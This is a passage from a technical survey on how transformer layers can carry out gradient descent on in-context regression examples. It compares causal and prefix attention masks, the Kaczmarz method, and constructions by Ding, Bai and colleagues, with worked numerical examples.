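$$\delta_j^{(l)} = y_j - \Big( w^{(l-1)} + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(y_i - w^{(l-1)\top} x_i\big)\, x_i \Big)^{\!\top} x_j .$$

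The large bracket is the next full-batch step, so it equals $w^{(l)}$, and the claim holds for layer $l$ too. The query has a zero in place of $y_j$, so its entry is $-w^{(l)\top} x_q$.

Here are the label entries in the running case, with $\eta = 0.2$ and a query input of 1:

| | Example (1, 2) | Example (2, 2) | Query | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
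| After layer 2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Limit | 0.8 | −0.4 | −1.2 | 1.2 |

The first layer multiplies each token's entry by its input and adds the products, which gives $2 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 2 = 6$. A tenth of this is 0.6, so each entry falls by 0.6 times its input. In the second layer the sum is $1.4 \cdot 1 + 0.8 \cdot 2 = 3$, so each entry falls by 0.3 times its input. The predictions after the first and second layers match those after one and two full-batch steps.

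The errors don't go to zero in this case, because no single weight fits both examples. At the limit the sum is $0.8 \cdot 1 - 0.4 \cdot 2 = 0$, so further layers change nothing. Ding and colleagues prove that the network approaches the least squares solution $w^*$ at a steady rate:

$$w^{(l)} - w^* = \Big(I - \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top\Big)\big(w^{(l-1)} - w^*\big) .$$

In the running case the factor is $1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, so each step halves the distance. If the learning rate $\eta$ exceeds 0.8, the factor falls below −1 and every layer makes the prediction worse.

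Ding and colleagues ran a network with these constructed weights on 64 random regression problems, each with 40 examples in 16 dimensions. They used a prefix mask, so the examples could all attend to one another. The error on new queries fell at the same rate as the error on the examples.

### What the proof assumes

Every example must be able to attend to every other. In the table, the first example's entry falls to 1.4 only because its token attends to the second example. A causal mask prevents this, so the same weights carry out a different procedure, but only from the second layer on.

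Each input must also share a token with its label, so the alternating format needs a copying layer first. Von Oswald and colleagues have each token copy the content of the next one, which a causal mask would block. Because every token does this, each label is also paired with the input that follows it. These false examples would enter the gradient, so the paper proposes removing them with a second attention head.

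Ding and colleagues stop the query from attending to itself so that it doesn't act as an example. Von Oswald and colleagues also exclude it from the keys and values, but add that one can drop this restriction if the starting weight is close to zero. Dropping it is safe for one layer, since a placeholder of 0 adds nothing to the sum. After the first layer, the entry is no longer 0, and a query that can attend to itself pulls its prediction towards zero. In the running case, this lowers the second prediction from 0.9 to 0.84 for a query input of 1, and from 2.7 to 1.08 for a query input of 3.

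### Starting from a weight other than zero

The proof above starts from zero, but this is a convenience. In an appendix, Ding and colleagues keep $w_0$ in the value matrix of every layer and show that the label entries become $y_j - (w^{(l)} - w_0)^\top x_j$. (Their proof sets the initial prediction to 0, where it should be $w_0^\top x_j$.)

In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) account for the starting weight once, before the first layer, using an embedding matrix that replaces each label $y_j$ with $y_j - w_0^\top x_j$ and puts $-w_0^\top x_q$ in the query's token. The tokens then hold the errors of the starting weight, so the attention layers can proceed as they would from a starting weight of zero. If $w_0 = 1$ in the running case, the entries start at 1, 0 and $-x_q$. The first layer's sum is 1, so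 the query's entry becomes $-1.1x_q$, which matches one full-batch step from 1 to 1.1.

Their Proposition 4.1 covers any number of layers and any starting weight. It also allows preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient at each step by a matrix $\Gamma_l$ so the learning rate can differ between directions. This matrix goes between the two inputs in the attention scores. Li and colleagues present the arbitrary starting weight as an advance on earlier work, including that of Ahn and colleagues, who start from zero. Ding and colleagues' appendix had already combined several layers with an arbitrary starting weight, but only for an ordinary learning rate.

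Li and colleagues need a non-zero starting weight because they use it to represent what a model has learned before it gets the prompt. They study cases in which true statements in a prompt lead to a wrong answer. When a prompt states twice that Rafael Nadal is not good at basketball, the smallest GPT-2 model outputs basketball as his best sport. In their simplified version, the starting weight gives the correct answer, and gradient steps on misleading examples pull the prediction away from it. They prove that if the training prompts are long enough, the best starting weight points in the average direction of the training tasks' weight vectors.

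### Correcting for curvature

In the construction so far, the inputs never change. Von Oswald and colleagues also describe a variant, which they call GD++, that transforms the inputs at the same time as the labels. It puts an identity matrix in the upper left block of $W_V$ and $-\gamma I$ in that of $P$, where $\gamma$ is a small number. The label entries change as before, and each input, including the query's, becomes

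$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma H)\, x_j, \qquad H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top .$$

The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. A gradient step multiplies the remaining error in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1 - \eta\lambda/n$, so it moves far in steep directions, where $\lambda$ is large, and makes slow progress in flat ones, where $\lambda$ is small. The same learning rate $\eta$ has to work for both.

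If two examples have inputs $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the eigenvalues of $H$ are 9 and 1. The best single step, with $\eta/n = 0.2$, reduces the error to only 80% of its original size in both directions. With $\gamma = 0.08$, GD++ changes the inputs to $(0.84, 0)$ and $(0, 0.92)$. The eigenvalues are then about 0.71 and 0.85, and the best single step reduces the error to 9%. The query's input changes in the same way, so the least squares prediction stays the same as long as $I - \gamma H$ is invertible. With one-dimensional inputs, as in the running case, $H$ has only one eigenvalue, so there is no difference between eigenvalues for GD++ to reduce.

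In general, an eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$. For prompts with 25 examples, von Oswald and colleagues report eigenvalues from 0.097 to 7.712 across 10,000 tasks, and a trained $\gamma$ of 0.099. This $\gamma$ leaves the smallest eigenvalue almost unchanged and keeps all the others below 1.5, so the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, falls from about 80 to less than 16. But $\gamma$ is a fixed weight, so it can't adapt to the prompt. A direction whose eigenvalue is close to $1/\gamma$ shrinks almost to nothing, and in these tests the condition numbers grew quickly once $\gamma$ exceeded 0.1.

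Whether GD++ counts as gradient descent depends partly on how one describes it. Von Oswald and colleagues treat the change to the inputs as a correction that speeds up the gradient steps. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025) argues that the iteration is closer to the Newton–Schulz method, which inverts a matrix by repeated multiplication. The two would match exactly only if GD++ rescaled the matrix at every layer, which it does not do.

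The second reading is easier to see when $\gamma = \eta/n$, because the layer then subtracts the same combination of examples from a token's input and from its label. If some weight fits all the examples exactly, it still fits them afterwards, so the layer has replaced the system of equations with one that has the same solution and is easier to solve. In *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) trained a softmax transformer on systems of 15 equations and found a similar update. They applied random rotations at every layer to make the learned computation easier to identify. The transformer's layers changed inputs and labels by nearly the same multiple of an attention-weighted sum, and the median condition number fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer.

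## What does a causal mask do to the linear-attention construction?

With a single layer, a causal mask doesn't change the prediction, because the query attends to every example with its original label. In the running case, the first layer predicts 0.6 with or without the mask.

The mask changes the content of the other tokens. The example (1, 2) can no longer attend to (2, 2), so the first layer lowers its label entry from 2 to 1.8, instead of to 1.4 as with full attention. In the second layer, the query attends to this altered entry, and the prediction is 0.94 instead of 0.9. The table continues the calculation, again with $\eta = 0.2$ and a query input of 1.

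| | Example (1, 2) | Example (2, 2) | Prediction, causal mask | Prediction, full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After layer 2 | 1.62 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.9 |
| After layer 6 | 1.06 | −0.55 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| After layer 20 | 0.24 | −0.16 | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |

The masked prediction passes the least squares answer of 1.2 at the fourth layer, peaks at the sixth, and then falls slowly toward 1. At two layers it is closer to least squares than the unmasked prediction, so the mask doesn't hurt accuracy at every depth. It does hurt accuracy in the limit of many layers. In that limit, the errors on both examples go to zero, even though no single weight fits both.

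### A separate weight for every position

Ding and colleagues obtain the masked update by ending the sum at the position of the token that is reading:

$$\delta_j^{(l)} = \delta_j^{(l-1)} - x_j^\top \sum_{i=1}^{j} \frac{\eta}{n}\, \delta_i^{(l-1)}\, x_i .$$

With full attention this sum is the same for all tokens, which is why one weight $w^{(l)}$ accounts for every entry. Under the mask the sum depends on $j$, so each position has a weight of its own. Proposition 2 of the paper shows that the label entries are $\delta_j^{(l)} = y_j - w_j^{(l)\top} x_j$, where the weights start at zero and follow

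$$w_j^{(l)} = w_j^{(l-1)} + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{j} \big(y_i - w_i^{(l-1)\top} x_i\big)\, x_i .$$

The query's prediction uses the last of these weights, $w_n$, which depends on all the examples. But the update to $w_n$ is not a gradient step, because the error on example $i$ is computed with $w_i$ instead of $w_n$. In the running case, the weights after one layer are $w_1 = 0.2$ and $w_2 = 0.6$. The error on the first example would be 1.4 with $w_2$, but its token holds 1.8, the error with $w_1$. The second layer therefore adds 0.34 to the prediction, whereas a gradient step would have added 0.3.

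The same thing happens in language models. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) points out that when a prompt contains ten examples, the model encodes the first without access to the other nine. So an example's internal representation depends on its place in the list, even though the query can attend to all ten.

### Where the layers end up

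To find the limit, Ding and colleagues write each weight as a combination of inputs, $w_j = a_1 x_1 + \cdots + a_j x_j$. A layer adds $\frac{\eta}{n}\delta_i$ to the coefficient $a_i$, and it adds the same amount for every position that reads example $i$. All positions therefore share one list of coefficients, of which position $j$ uses the first $j$. The coefficients stop changing when every error is zero, which gives a triangular system of equations (Proposition 4):

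$$
\begin{pmatrix}
x_1^\top x_1 & 0 & \cdots & 0 \\
x_1^\top x_2 & x_2^\top x_2 & \cdots & 0 \\
\vdots & \vdots & \ddots & \vdots \\
x_1^\top x_n & x_2^\top x_n & \cdots & x_n^\top x_n
\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} a_1 \\ a_2 \\ \vdots \\ a_n \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} y_1 \\ y_2 \\ \vdots \\ y_n \end{pmatrix} .
$$

The mask puts zeros above the diagonal, so the system can be solved from the top down and has a solution as long as no input is zero. In the running case the equations are $a_1 = 2$ and $2a_1 + 4a_2 = 2$, so $a_2 = -0.5$ and the final weight is $2 \cdot 1 - 0.5 \cdot 2 = 1$. Without the mask, the first equation would be $a_1 + 2a_2 = 2$, which contradicts the second. This explains the zeros in the table's last row, since each token ends with a weight that fits its own label, and these weights can differ between tokens.

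Row $j+1$ of the system also shows how one position's limit follows from the one before. It says that $y_{j+1} = w_j^\top x_{j+1} + a_{j+1} \lVert x_{j+1} \rVert^2$. Solving for $a_{j+1}$ and adding $a_{j+1} x_{j+1}$ to $w_j$ gives Proposition 5:

$$w_{j+1} = w_j - \frac{1}{\lVert x_{j+1} \rVert^2}\, \big(w_j^\top x_{j+1} - y_{j+1}\big)\, x_{j+1} .$$

This is online gradient descent, but the step size is $1/\lVert x \rVert^2$ instead of the learning rate $\eta$. That step is exactly large enough to fit the newest example, and $\eta$ affects only how quickly the layers converge. In the running case, the weight goes from 0 to 2, which fits $(1, 2)$, and then to 1, which fits $(2, 2)$. The final weight has a loss of 0.25, compared with 0.2 for least squares. In the reverse order, the weight ends at 2, with a loss of 1. When inputs are single numbers, each step replaces the old weight completely,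 so the last example alone determines the final weight.

Ding and colleagues describe the convergence as linear, meaning the distance to the limit eventually shrinks by a constant factor per layer. Each example $i$ has its own factor, $1 - \frac{\eta}{n}\lVert x_i \rVert^2$. In the running case the factors are 0.9 and 0.6, and the slower one, 0.9, dominates after a few layers. With full attention the factor is 0.5.

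Early positions sum over fewer than $n$ examples, so $\eta/n$ may seem too small a factor for them. Ding and colleagues also tried dividing by $j$ at position $j$. The limit is then a similar online procedure that multiplies the previous weight by $j/(j+1)$ before each step. Later steps have to make up for this shrinkage, and in their tests the procedure converged more slowly with the number of examples than the original version.

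### Exact data, wrong answer

The examples in the running case contradict each other, but the masked network can also fail when a weight fits every example exactly. Suppose the inputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, with labels 1 and 2. Full attention converges to the weight $(1, 1)$, which fits both. Under the mask, the first step gives $(1, 0)$, which predicts 1 for the second input, an error of 1. That input has squared length 2, so the second step adds half of $(1, 1)$ and the weight ends at $(1.5, 0.5)$. This fits the second example but predicts 1.5 instead of 1 for the first.

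Reversing the examples removes the problem. The first step then moves the weight straight to $(1, 1)$, and the second leaves it there. Listing both examples twice in the original order also helps. The second pass moves the weight from $(1.5, 0.5)$ to $(1.25, 0.75)$, and each further pass halves the distance to $(1, 1)$.

### The Kaczmarz method

The rule in Proposition 5 is Stefan Kaczmarz's 1937 method for solving systems of linear equations. Each labelled example is one equation, $w^\top x_i = y_i$, and the weight vectors that satisfy it form a hyperplane. The method moves the current weight vector to the nearest point on the next equation's hyperplane. If the labels are exact, each step removes the part of the weight error that lies in the direction of $x_i$ and leaves the rest unchanged, so the error never grows.

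How fast it shrinks depends on the directions of the inputs. If they are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, each example removes on average $1/d$ of the squared error. In their experiments on constructed weights, Ding and colleagues used $d = 16$, with the entries of $x$ uniform between −1 and 1 and the entries of the true $w$ standard normal. From these figures one can work out the expected squared error on a query after $n$ examples and infinitely many layers:

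$$\frac{16}{3} \left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^{n} .$$

For 40 examples this is 0.40, and it falls below 0.01 at 98. The measured results agree: with 40 examples and up to 50 layers, the causal network's errors on the examples kept falling, but its query error stayed above 0.1, unlike the prefix network's. Ding and colleagues also computed the causal limit for longer prompts and found that the error fell below 0.01 only with more than 100 examples. Least squares needs only 16, because 16 exact equations generally determine 16 unknowns.

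They also shifted the average input entry from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, and the causal limit converged more slowly with each shift. The shifted inputs point in nearly the same direction, so successive steps keep correcting the same part of the error. With a mean of 3, an example removes about 0.2% of the squared error in any direction perpendicular to the average input, compared with about 6% when the mean is 0.

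So the masked construction reaches the right weight on exact data if the prompt is long and varied enough. Sander and Peyré (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, prove a version of this for causal transformers. Their sequences follow a hidden rule $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$, so each token is the label of the one before. A first layer pairs neighbouring tokens, and identical layers then apply a masked update much like the one above. The prediction approaches the true next token as the sequence grows if $f$ is a rotation or reflection, or if the sequence repeats itself. If all tokens have the same length and the step size is right, $t$ layers are enough to reach the limit at position $t$ exactly. Sander and Peyré write the remaining error as a product of projections, one for each token, and identify this with the Kaczmarz method.

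Noise changes the conclusion. Because the step size never shrinks, Ding and colleagues argue, the causal network may miss the optimum however many examples it receives. For exact labels this worry is often unfounded. When the method picks equations at random from a solvable system, it converges exponentially fast, a result that *A Note on Randomized Kaczmarz Algorithm for Solving Doubly-Noisy Linear Systems* (2023) credits to Strohmer and Vershynin. For noisy labels *Randomized Kaczmarz solver for noisy linear systems* (2009) proves a bound with a second term that doesn't go away:

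$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert w_k - w \rVert^2 \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{R}\Big)^{k} \lVert w_0 - w \rVert^2 + R\gamma^2 .$$

Here $w$ is the true weight, $k$ is the number of steps, $R$ is larger when the inputs are closer to parallel, and $\gamma$ is the largest distance that noise shifts any equation. The estimated weight approaches a ball around $w$ and then keeps moving inside it.

Suppose the inputs are standard normal in 16 dimensions and the labels have noise of variance $\sigma^2$. On average, each step removes a sixteenth of the squared error and adds $\sigma^2/14$. These balance when the squared error is about $1.14\sigma^2$, which gives the size of that ball. Because the last step always fits the newest label exactly, including its noise, the network's mean squared prediction error stays slightly above the noise variance, even on an endless prompt. The corresponding error for least squares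 shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

Averaging the weights would help, but the masked network returns only the last one. *Where Have All the Kaczmarz Iterates Gone?* (2025) shows that the ball is smallest when centred on the least squares solution of the noisy data. In the running case, suppose the method repeatedly draws one of the two examples at random, with probabilities proportional to the squared inputs. The weight is then 1 with probability 4/5 and 2 with probability 1/5, so its average is 1.2, the least squares answer.

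The Kaczmarz step is suboptimal for regression, but some recent architectures deliberately use it to update a memory. The delta rule from the previous section becomes the rule in Proposition 5 when its learning rate is $1/\lVert k_i \rVert^2$. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (Zou, Ren and Liu, 2026) builds a recurrent layer with this learning rate, adding one learned factor that can make the step smaller and another that lets old content fade. With both factors set to 1, this single layer solves the same triangular system that Ding and colleagues' masked network solves with a deep stack. A language model with 0.4 billion parameters that used the layer reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 8.09, against 8.50 for a similar model whose step size ignored the length of the key.

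### Is a causal model worse after training?

The title *CausalLM Is Not Optimal for In-Context Learning* is broader than the theorem supports. The propositions concern one choice of weights, which suits full attention, and Ding and colleagues use the same weights under a causal mask. Other weights might work better in a causal network. To test whether the disadvantage remains after training, they trained standard softmax transformers with 24 layers, 128 hidden units and two heads on 64,000 sequences. Each sequence had 40 examples in 16 dimensions. Some models reused one layer 24 times, and others had separate weights for each layer. The table gives the errors on new queries, measured as mean squared error for the regression tasks and as the share of wrong answers for three-class classification.

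| Task | Reused layer, prefix | Reused layer, causal | Separate layers, prefix | Separate layers, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.0086 | 0.19 | 0.0025 | 0.016 |
| Regression with a sigmoid | 0.00015 | 0.0027 | 0.00009 | 0.0029 |
| Classification | 24.1% | 27.0% | 27.6% | 32.1% |

The prefix mask gives a lower error than the causal mask in every comparison. But the largest gap in linear regression, 0.0086 with the prefix mask against 0.19 with the causal mask, is partly due to the training setup. The models with a reused layer were trained with an extra penalty that pushed their outputs at the context examples towards zero, as in the construction. Without this penalty, the causal error falls to 0.050 and the prefix error to 0.0067.

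The trained causal models also do better than the constructed one. With separate layers, their error is 0.016, about a twenty-fifth of the 0.40 that the masked construction approaches with depth on the same kind of data. Sander and Peyré started a six-layer softmax model from their own causal construction and trained it further. From about the twentieth token on, it beat the infinitely deep version of that construction. So the fixed points of Propositions 4 and 5 don't limit how low a causal transformer's error can go, and they can't fully explain why the trained ones lag behind.

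When Ding and colleagues gave the models with separate layers only 16 examples, the causal error was 1.12 and the prefix error 0.97, a ratio of 1.2. At 40 examples, the number used in training, the ratio was more than 6. Shuffling the examples during training, so that the causal models received the same examples in different orders, cut the causal classification error from 32.1% to 26.2%, almost the same as the prefix model's 26.1%. In linear regression, shuffling reduced the causal error only to 0.011, still four times that of the prefix model.

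Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, which compared a GPT-2-style causal model with an encoder in which all the examples attend to one another. On 20-dimensional linear regression, the two were nearly indistinguishable, and both closely matched least squares once the prompt had more than 20 examples. They also performed similarly on noisy labels, decision trees and small neural networks.

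These results may be compatible. In Ding and colleagues' task, always predicting zero gives an error of about 5.3, so 0.016 and 0.0025 are 0.3% and 0.05% of that baseline. A sixfold difference between two such small errors would be hard to see on an ordinary plot. Liu and colleagues also prove error bounds of the same order for both kinds of training, but these have less bearing on the question because they are upper bounds, and the actual errors could still differ. The theory also treats the context as an unordered collection and lets every example attend to all the others in both cases. It compares predicting from earlier examples with predicting from all the others, and leaves out the effect of a causal mask inside the network.

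### Prefix masks in language models

Ding and colleagues' most direct comparison for language models uses T5, a family of Google models. They pretrained a decoder-only version from scratch for each mask at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned it on instructions with the same mask. The prompts contained five worked examples for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and three for BBH, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks.

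| Accuracy (%) | MMLU, prefix | MMLU, causal | BBH, prefix | BBH, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 28.8 | 28.0 | 27.4 | 24.8 |
| Large | 32.0 | 26.9 | 32.2 | 29.8 |
| XL | 39.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 32.0 |

At the XL size, the difference on MMLU is 9 points, but these models learned to fill in missing stretches of text rather than predict the next token. Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned three sizes of PaLM 2, which Google had pretrained on a mixture of objectives, and found MMLU gains of 3.3 to 3.8 points from the prefix mask. In a footnote, they do not claim an advantage for models pretrained only with a causal mask, which is how decoder-only models are usually pretrained.

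Besides letting examples attend to later examples, a prefix mask lets each word of the prompt attend to later words in the same example or question. One experiment separates the two effects. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned PaLI-X, a model of images and text with 55 billion parameters, to write captions from four examples, using a different mask on its encoder each time. The full prefix mask scored 106.7 on a measure of similarity to human captions, and a causal mask scored 102.3. An intermediate mask, which allowed full attention within each example but not to later ones, scored 104.8. Access to later examples accounts for 1.9 of the 4.4 points between the prefix and causal masks. With eight examples, it accounts for 1.5 of the 2.6 points.

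Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, show that the causal mask can greatly affect accuracy even within a single question. They tested 21 decoder-only language models on four-option reading comprehension questions. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came last. In the passage-last order, the mask prevents the options from attending to the passage. To test whether this caused the drop, Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. Repeating the options after the passage in the passage-last order raised accuracy by 8.2 points. The experiment reorders parts of a question rather than solved examples, but the mechanism is the same as in the regression construction, where later tokens can attend to earlier ones but can't change their representations.

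Developers have tried several ways to relax this restriction:

- *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) trains models both to predict the next token and to fill in masked ones. Most of these models scored over one percentage point higher with a prefix mask than with a causal one, with no further training.
- *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) starts from models pretrained with a causal mask and uses a few hours of fine-tuning to teach them full attention over the prompt. The generated text stays causal, so the model can still store and reuse earlier computations as it writes.
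- Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, keep the causal order of prediction but update the keys of earlier tokens as more text arrives. Their models had lower perplexity than standard causal ones at every size they tested.

For some tasks, a causal mask is an obstacle whatever the weights. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) studies restoring a shuffled sequence to its original order, which requires information to pass from later tokens to earlier ones. Removing the mask raised accuracy from chance to nearly perfect. Linear regression is different because only the query has to produce an answer, and it can access all the data even with the mask. So although Ding and colleagues' weights fail, other weights might still reach the least squares answer.

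## Can a decoder-only transformer still minimise the loss over all its examples?

A decoder-only transformer can still minimise the loss over all its examples if the query's token stores its own weight. The residual-updating weights fail under a causal mask because the query relies on errors that earlier positions computed. The query can still read all the raw examples, though, so it can use its own weight to recompute the error on each one at every layer.

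### Each position computes its own errors

Suppose that token $j$ holds $x_j$, $y_j$, a constant 1 and an estimate $w_j$, which starts at zero. Choose the attention matrices so that

$$q_j = \begin{pmatrix} w_j \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_i = \begin{pmatrix} x_i \\ y_i \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_i = x_i .$$

The attention score is then $s_{ij} = w_j^\top x_i - y_i$, which is the error that position $j$'s weight makes on example $i$. Linear attention multiplies each input by this score and adds up the results. If the output projection multiplies the sum by $-\eta/n$ and writes it into the rows for $w_j$, the layer computes

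$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i \le j} \big(w_j^\top x_i - y_i\big)\, x_i .$$

The sum is the exact gradient of half the squared error, summed over the first $j$ examples. At the query, the sum covers all $n$ examples, so the layer takes a full-batch step. This update has $w_j$ inside the bracket, where the masked update in the previous section had $w_i$. The layer writes only to the rows for the weight, so the examples' inputs and labels stay unchanged at every depth.

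The constant 1 supplies the third factor that linear attention needs for the product $y_i x_i$.

Keeping $x_q$ in separate rows makes the query's key and value zero, which stops the query from acting as an example. After the last step, one more layer multiplies the weight in the query's token by $x_q$. This layer can use $x_q$ as the query vector and each token's weight as its key. Other tokens hold different weights, so the value is a flag that is 1 in the query's token and 0 elsewhere. A decoder with $L + 1$ layers of linear attention, one head per layer and no MLP can therefore take $L$ full-batch steps exactly. Its tokens need $3d + 3$ entries.

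Here is the calculation at the query in the running case, with examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$ and $\eta = 0.2$:

| Weight before the layer | Error on (1, 2) | Error on (2, 2) | Sum of errors times inputs | Weight after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −3 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | −1.1 | −0.2 | −1.5 | 1.05 |
| 1.2 (limit) | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |

These are the full-batch values, and their limit is the least squares answer. The masked residual-updating network gave 0.94 after two layers and approached 1. Swapping the two examples no longer changes the output at the query, because the gradient is a sum over examples. So a deep network with a causal mask can produce an output that does not depend on the order of its examples.

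### Signed errors from ReLU attention

ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero, but errors can have either sign. Two heads solve this, because any number $s$ satisfies

$$s = \max(s, 0) - \max(-s, 0) .$$

One head uses the error as its score and subtracts the weighted inputs from $w$, while the other uses the negated error and adds them. In the first step of the running case, both errors are negative, so only the second head contributes. At the limit, the error is 0.4 on $(2, 2)$, which the first head handles, and −0.8 on $(1, 2)$, which the second handles. Once multiplied by the inputs, the two contributions are both 0.8 in size but opposite in sign, so $w$ does not change.

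Bai and colleagues build their network this way, for an encoder with full attention and the joint format. They also use the ReLU to exclude the query. They choose a number $R$ that bounds the scores and subtract $2R$ from the score of any token flagged as the query. The result is always negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. Every token in their encoder attends to the same examples, so all tokens carry identical copies of $w$.

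Their Theorem 13 covers $L$ gradient steps from zero in $L + 1$ layers, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. The first $L$ layers are identical, and the last multiplies the weight by the query's input. The theorem assumes bounded inputs, labels and weights, and a curvature of at most $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the running example the curvature is $(1 + 4)/2 = 2.5$, which allows learning rates up to 0.8, the same threshold found earlier for the unmasked network.

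For squared loss the two heads compute the gradient exactly. For other losses the heads approximate the derivative, and the theorem bounds the accumulated error. If the derivative is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ and no input is longer than $B_x$, then after $l$ layers

$$\lVert \hat w^{(l)} - w^{(l)} \rVert \le l\, \eta\, B_x\, \varepsilon ,$$

where $\hat w^{(l)}$ is the network's weight and $w^{(l)}$ is the result of exact gradient descent. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\eta = 0.2$ and $B_x = 2$, each layer adds at most 0.0004, so 50 layers add at most 0.02.

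The error grows only linearly because a gradient step on a convex function, with a small enough learning rate, never moves two weights further apart. Akyürek and colleagues' construction lacked this kind of guarantee for repeated steps. Without convexity, the error can grow exponentially with depth.

### How many layers does the minimum take?

Gradient descent only approaches the minimum, so the depth depends on the accuracy required. Theorem 4 of Bai and colleagues gives a figure for ridge regression, including the case without a penalty. Let $\kappa$ be the condition number of the loss, penalty included. If $B_w/2$ bounds the length of the solution, a network with at most three heads per layer gets within $\varepsilon$ of the ridge prediction using

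$$L = \Big\lceil 2\kappa \ln \frac{B_x B_w}{2\varepsilon} \Big\rceil + 1$$

layers. The third head handles the penalty. For a condition number of 5 and a thousandfold reduction in the initial error bound, the formula gives $2 \cdot 5 \cdot \ln 1000 \approx 69.1$, which rounds up to 70 steps, plus one layer for the prediction, so 71 in total. A condition number of 50 raises this to 692.

The figure is a loose upper bound. With the theorem's learning rate, each step multiplies the slowest-shrinking part of the error by at most $1 - 1/\kappa = 0.8$, so 31 steps, or 32 layers, are enough to reduce the error a thousandfold. The best fixed learning rate for this range of curvatures lowers the factor to 2/3 and the depth to 19 layers.

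The number of examples doesn't appear in the formula, so a prompt with 1,000 examples needs no more layers than one with 40 if the condition number is the same. By contrast, a single-sample construction in the style of Akyürek and colleagues needs new layers for every example.

Minimising the average loss also helps when labels are noisy. Bai and colleagues use Theorem 4 to derive a network whose expected squared error exceeds that of the best linear predictor by about $d\sigma^2/N$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise variance and $N$ is the number of examples. This excess vanishes as the prompt grows, while the masked residual-updating network's excess does not.

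### Losses other than squared error

For logistic regression, the usual method for predicting a label of 0 or 1, the derivative of the loss is the sigmoid of the prediction, minus the label. A finite number of ReLU heads can only approximate the sigmoid, because it is curved and they produce functions made of straight pieces. Theorem 7 of Bai and colleagues covers this and similar losses. The depth still grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy, but the bound on the number of heads grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error, so halving the error quadruples the bound.

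That bound comes from a general approximation result and is pessimistic for logistic regression. Eleven line segments of equal width can approximate the sigmoid to within 0.01 between −5 and 5, so a layer could compute the derivative of the loss to that accuracy with about a dozen heads.

The Lasso adds a penalty on the absolute values of the weight's entries, which sets many of them to exactly zero. After each gradient step, the MLP moves every entry a fixed distance towards zero and stops it there if it would cross. Two heads are enough, but the depth that guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in the loss is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, so reducing this error a hundredfold multiplies the depth by about 100. In ridge regression with a condition number of 5, reducing the error in the prediction a hundredfold adds about 46 layers.

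Bai and colleagues also train a two-layer neural network in context, using two transformer layers for each approximate gradient step. Unlike the SGD program of Giannou and colleagues, this procedure uses all the examples at each step and has explicit bounds on the transformer's size. But the loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the guarantee that the steps stay close to exact gradient descent is much weaker, and no theorem ensures that they reach the global minimum.

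### What is proved for decoders?

All these theorems concern encoders. In an appendix, Bai and colleagues discuss how to extend them to a causal mask and the alternating format. The only result they prove there, Proposition B.1, is about the format. It shows that a two-layer decoder with three heads per layer can copy each input into the token of its label and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

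The copying relies on a small trick. Number the input–label pairs, and let $m$ be the difference between two tokens' pair numbers. Then

$$\max(m+1, 0) - 2\max(m, 0) + \max(m-1, 0)$$

is 1 if $m = 0$ and 0 for every other whole number. Three heads compute the three terms, so each label's token receives the input with the same number. The first layer prepares the squared pair numbers that these scores need.

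The appendix covers the extension of gradient descent itself in one paragraph, without a separate proof. It proposes letting each token record its own sequence of weights and dividing the scores at position $i$ by $i - 1$ instead of $i$, which makes the learning rate the same everywhere. An input that follows $j$ complete examples is at position $2j + 1$ and can read $j$ tokens that hold both an input and a label. Dividing by $2j$ gives half the mean gradient for every $j$, and doubling the values corrects this. Dividing by $2j + 1$ would give a fraction of the mean gradient that rises from a third towards a half along the prompt.

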